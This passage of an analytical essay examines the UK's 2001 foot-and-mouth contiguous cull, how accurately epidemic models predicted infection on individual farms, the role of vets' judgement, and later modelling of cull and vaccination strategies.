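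Scotland's experience seems to offer some support for the cull. Dumfries and Galloway carried out both the 3 km and contiguous culls more fully than other areas and soon contained the disease. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (2003) reports that Scotland's outbreak lasted 90 days and that teams killed 132,000 animals on infected farms and 624,000 on other farms to control the disease. But the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry also found that Scotland had planned better, acted faster and worked more closely with farmers, any of which could have shortened the outbreak.

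Official bodies disagreed about whether the cull worked. The inquiry credited it with helping to control the disease, but had not set out to analyse the epidemiological data. A European Parliament committee's draft report, quoted in The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*, called it "controversial and doubtful" whether the strategy had curbed the epidemic. Both views can be right if the cull came too late to start the decline in cases but still shortened the epidemic.

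### Predicting an epidemic and predicting a farm

A model that correctly forecasts an epidemic's size may still fail to predict which farms will be infected. In 2008, Tildesley and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to regional totals and then checking its predictions for individual farms. Starting from the situation on 23 February 2001, a typical simulation correctly predicted for 92% of farms whether they would be infected, culled or unaffected by the end of the epidemic. About 95% of farms were unaffected, so predicting that every farm would be unaffected would have been right more often.

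The simulation identified only about 12% of the farms that reported infection, and about 11% of the farms it flagged went on to report infection. That is still far better than chance, since only about 1% of all farms reported infection. Combining many simulations improved the predictions. When the researchers set a threshold that flagged about 2,000 farms, a quarter of those farms had reported infection. A lower threshold caught half of the infected farms but also flagged about 4,000 others.

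The model was less useful within Cumbria, the worst-affected area. The researchers used an odds ratio to measure how well it distinguished infected farms from others, where 1 means no better than chance. Over the whole epidemic, the ratio was 13.4 for Great Britain but only 1.9 for Cumbria. Much of the national figure probably came from predicting that farms in Cumbria were at higher risk than farms in Surrey, which didn't help a vet choose between two farms in the same Cumbrian valley. Forecasts for the next two weeks did better, with an average ratio of about 14 in Cumbria, because they used the latest cases. Nationally, though, they identified fewer than 10% of the farms about to report infection.

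Tildesley and colleagues reply that chance limits any prediction of which farms will be infected. Two runs of the same model agreed on only 13.5% of infected farms, so matching 12% of the real ones was close to the best it could do. This is a good defence of the model as a description of the epidemic, but it also means its predictions about any one farm did not warrant much confidence.

Local facts missing from a model may also explain some of what looks like chance in it. The National Audit Office notes that farmers around Hexham, in Northumberland, were used to helping each other with farm work, which could spread the virus. A local vet might know which farmers had worked together that week, but the model gave the same risk to any two farms with the same animals at the same distance from an infected one.

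### Reviewing a farm in 48 hours

A vet who visited a contiguous farm within the 48-hour target could not prove that it was free of infection, because newly infected animals would look healthy. The Pirbright laboratory could confirm some positive samples in three or four hours, but a negative result could take up to four days.

The vet could still check whether the model's assumptions fitted the farm. The livestock might be in a shed far from the shared boundary, or the farmer might have kept vehicles and visitors away. The species also mattered. Alex Donaldson, a Pirbright expert who advised the government, argued for culling exposed sheep but watching exposed cattle closely. Sheep often show few signs, and in 2001 vets typically diagnosed the disease in sheep five days or more after signs appeared, compared with two days in cattle.

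This conflicts with the model's ranking, in which cattle farms were more likely to catch the virus. Both can be right, because a farm's chance of infection is different from its chance of being infected without anyone noticing. Sparing a cattle herd that a vet inspects every day may be safer than sparing a sheep flock with a lower chance of infection.

Watching farms required vets that the ministry didn't have in March. By 20 March, 8,365 farms lay within 3 km of an infected one, and the ministry had planned to inspect each every 48 hours. Overstretched vets were managing at most ten farms a day, so these inspections would have occupied about 420 vets full-time. The ministry had started the epidemic with just over 300 for all its work, and it abandoned the inspections in Cumbria. Because the ministry could not carry out the main alternative to the modellers' advice, following that advice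 was not simply automation bias.

The law allowed vets to grant exceptions to the cull throughout the epidemic, but their freedom to do so depended on where they worked. In Wales, they assessed the risk to each farm from the start because the Welsh rural affairs minister insisted on it. In Devon, about a fifth of affected farmers asked the local control centre to reconsider. Across Britain, teams did not cull about a seventh of the farms designated as contiguous. On 24 April, the official in charge at Exeter warned that the policy was increasingly seen "not to be capable of application".

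Two days later, the ministry relaxed the rule. Vets could now spare cattle and certain rare breeds of sheep after considering how exposed the animals had been and how well the farm kept infection out. By then there were enough vets to monitor the spared farms, and the epidemic was shrinking, so each mistake was likely to spread the disease to fewer farms.

Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull*, examined how vets used their judgement in Cumbria from May to September. Vets ordered fewer culls than an automatic rule would have, and made some of them smaller, while still removing the animals at risk of direct infection. The study estimates that contiguous farms had a 5% risk of catching the virus directly from their neighbour and a 12% risk of catching it indirectly. Although the study shares two authors with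 the paper by Mansley and colleagues, and vets had far more time in May than in March, it is the best evidence that expert review could spare farms without letting the disease spread.

Delay also did harm. After 27 March, teams culled only 45% of contiguous farms within 48 hours, and 37% took more than 72 hours. The Imperial team calculated that meeting both targets from 1 April would have reduced the number of farms infected by 16% and the number culled by 30%. A review that took an extra day on every farm could therefore have lost more animals than it saved. Vets would have done better to review only the farms where the map was most likely to be wrong, such as those with scattered fields, and to cull the rest at once.

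Human decisions changed the cull, though not always for the better. The model in the 2008 study correctly identified only 20–25% of culled farms, although two runs of the model could agree on more than 60% over short periods. The later study found that the pre-emptive culls fell disproportionately on small sheep farms, which had a relatively low risk. This may be partly because owners of prime cattle resisted most fiercely. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. However, their estimate relies on the model's risk calculations, so it may understate the benefit of culling sheep whose infections vets would have missed.

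### What nobody can learn from a culled farm

Everyone can see the mistake when a vet spares a farm that later becomes infected, but culling a farm that would have stayed healthy looks the same as a successful cull, because in both cases the farm never reports the disease. An official who looked only at visible mistakes would conclude that culling was always the safer choice.

Vets had laboratory test results for only about 5% of the contiguous farms they culled, and 30% of the tested farms were positive. The National Audit Office warns that these farms were not a random sample, since vets often tested animals because they showed signs of disease. If none of the untested farms was infected, the infected share of all contiguous farms culled would be 1.5%. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates as low as a few per cent for the share of all pre-emptively culled farms that were infected.

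A negative test doesn't prove that a cull was unnecessary. The animals might have caught the virus too recently for a test to detect it, or the vet might have sampled the wrong sheep in a large flock. Even a perfect test would show only whether the farm was infected on the day of the cull, not whether the virus would have arrived the following week or whether removing a healthy herd had protected other farms.

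Farms that escaped the cull provide some of the missing evidence. O'Hare (2002), a temporary veterinary inspector who worked from Newcastle, reports in the submission *Lessons Learned Foot and Mouth Inquiry, 2002* that many contiguous farms stayed free of disease after officials missed them or their owners appealed. But farms often won appeals because their animals were well separated from the infected ones, so they were probably safer than the culled farms. One inspector's recollections also can't show how many spared farms did become infected.

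The ministry could have learned much more, without delaying the slaughter, by taking samples from a random selection of culled farms and storing them until the laboratory had time to test them. If 10 of 200 sampled farms had tested positive, the share of culled farms infected would probably have been between about 2% and 9%, well below the 17% in the modellers' advice. The 17% is not directly comparable because it includes farms that would have caught the virus later, but such a low result in early April would have been a good reason to review the policy before the end of the month. In 2004, the Royal Society was still calling for research to establish whether culling beyond infected farms and dangerous contacts was necessary.

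### Using models after 2001

Later work suggests that the rule for culling contiguous farms should not have been the same nationwide. A 2009 study simulated outbreaks that began in different counties, with and without contiguous culling.

| Where the outbreak begins | Farms lost without contiguous culling | Farms lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumbria | 9,207 | 6,018 |
| Devon | 1,029 | 469 |
| Surrey | 30 | 32 |
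| Norfolk | 28 | 29 |

In Surrey and Norfolk, where livestock farms are sparse, the contiguous cull increased the average number of farms lost by only one or two, whereas culling too little in Cumbria could lead to the loss of thousands. Tildesley and colleagues therefore conclude that culling too little is much riskier than culling too much. Their comparison is reasonable as a count of farms, but it treats losing a healthy herd as no worse than losing an infected one.

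When foot-and-mouth returned to Surrey in 2007, researchers developed a way to estimate each farm's chance of having an undetected infection. The University of Warwick says the method is meant to target surveillance, which is a much better use of an uncertain prediction about a single farm than culling. If the estimate is wrong, a vet makes an unnecessary visit, but the visit produces evidence that can improve the next estimate.

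Researchers are still using models to design culls. *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks* (2024) tested strategies only in simulated outbreaks in four UK counties, varying the target density of farms, the radius of the cull and the number of farms that teams could cull each day. In a real outbreak, a vet would find these strategies especially hard to review, because the reason for culling a farm would be the number of other farms around it, even if the owner proved that the herd was healthy.

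Vaccination can also reduce the number of susceptible animals without killing them. The government considered vaccinating cattle in Cumbria in 2001 but dropped the plan after farmers' unions and parts of the food industry opposed it. One difficulty was telling vaccinated animals from infected carriers, which modern tests can do. Vaccines take time to work, so they cannot protect a farm that the virus reaches the day after vaccination. But the 2009 study found that where vaccination is in use, adding a contiguous cull tends to increase the number of farms lost, because many of the animals culled on neighbouring farms would already be protected.
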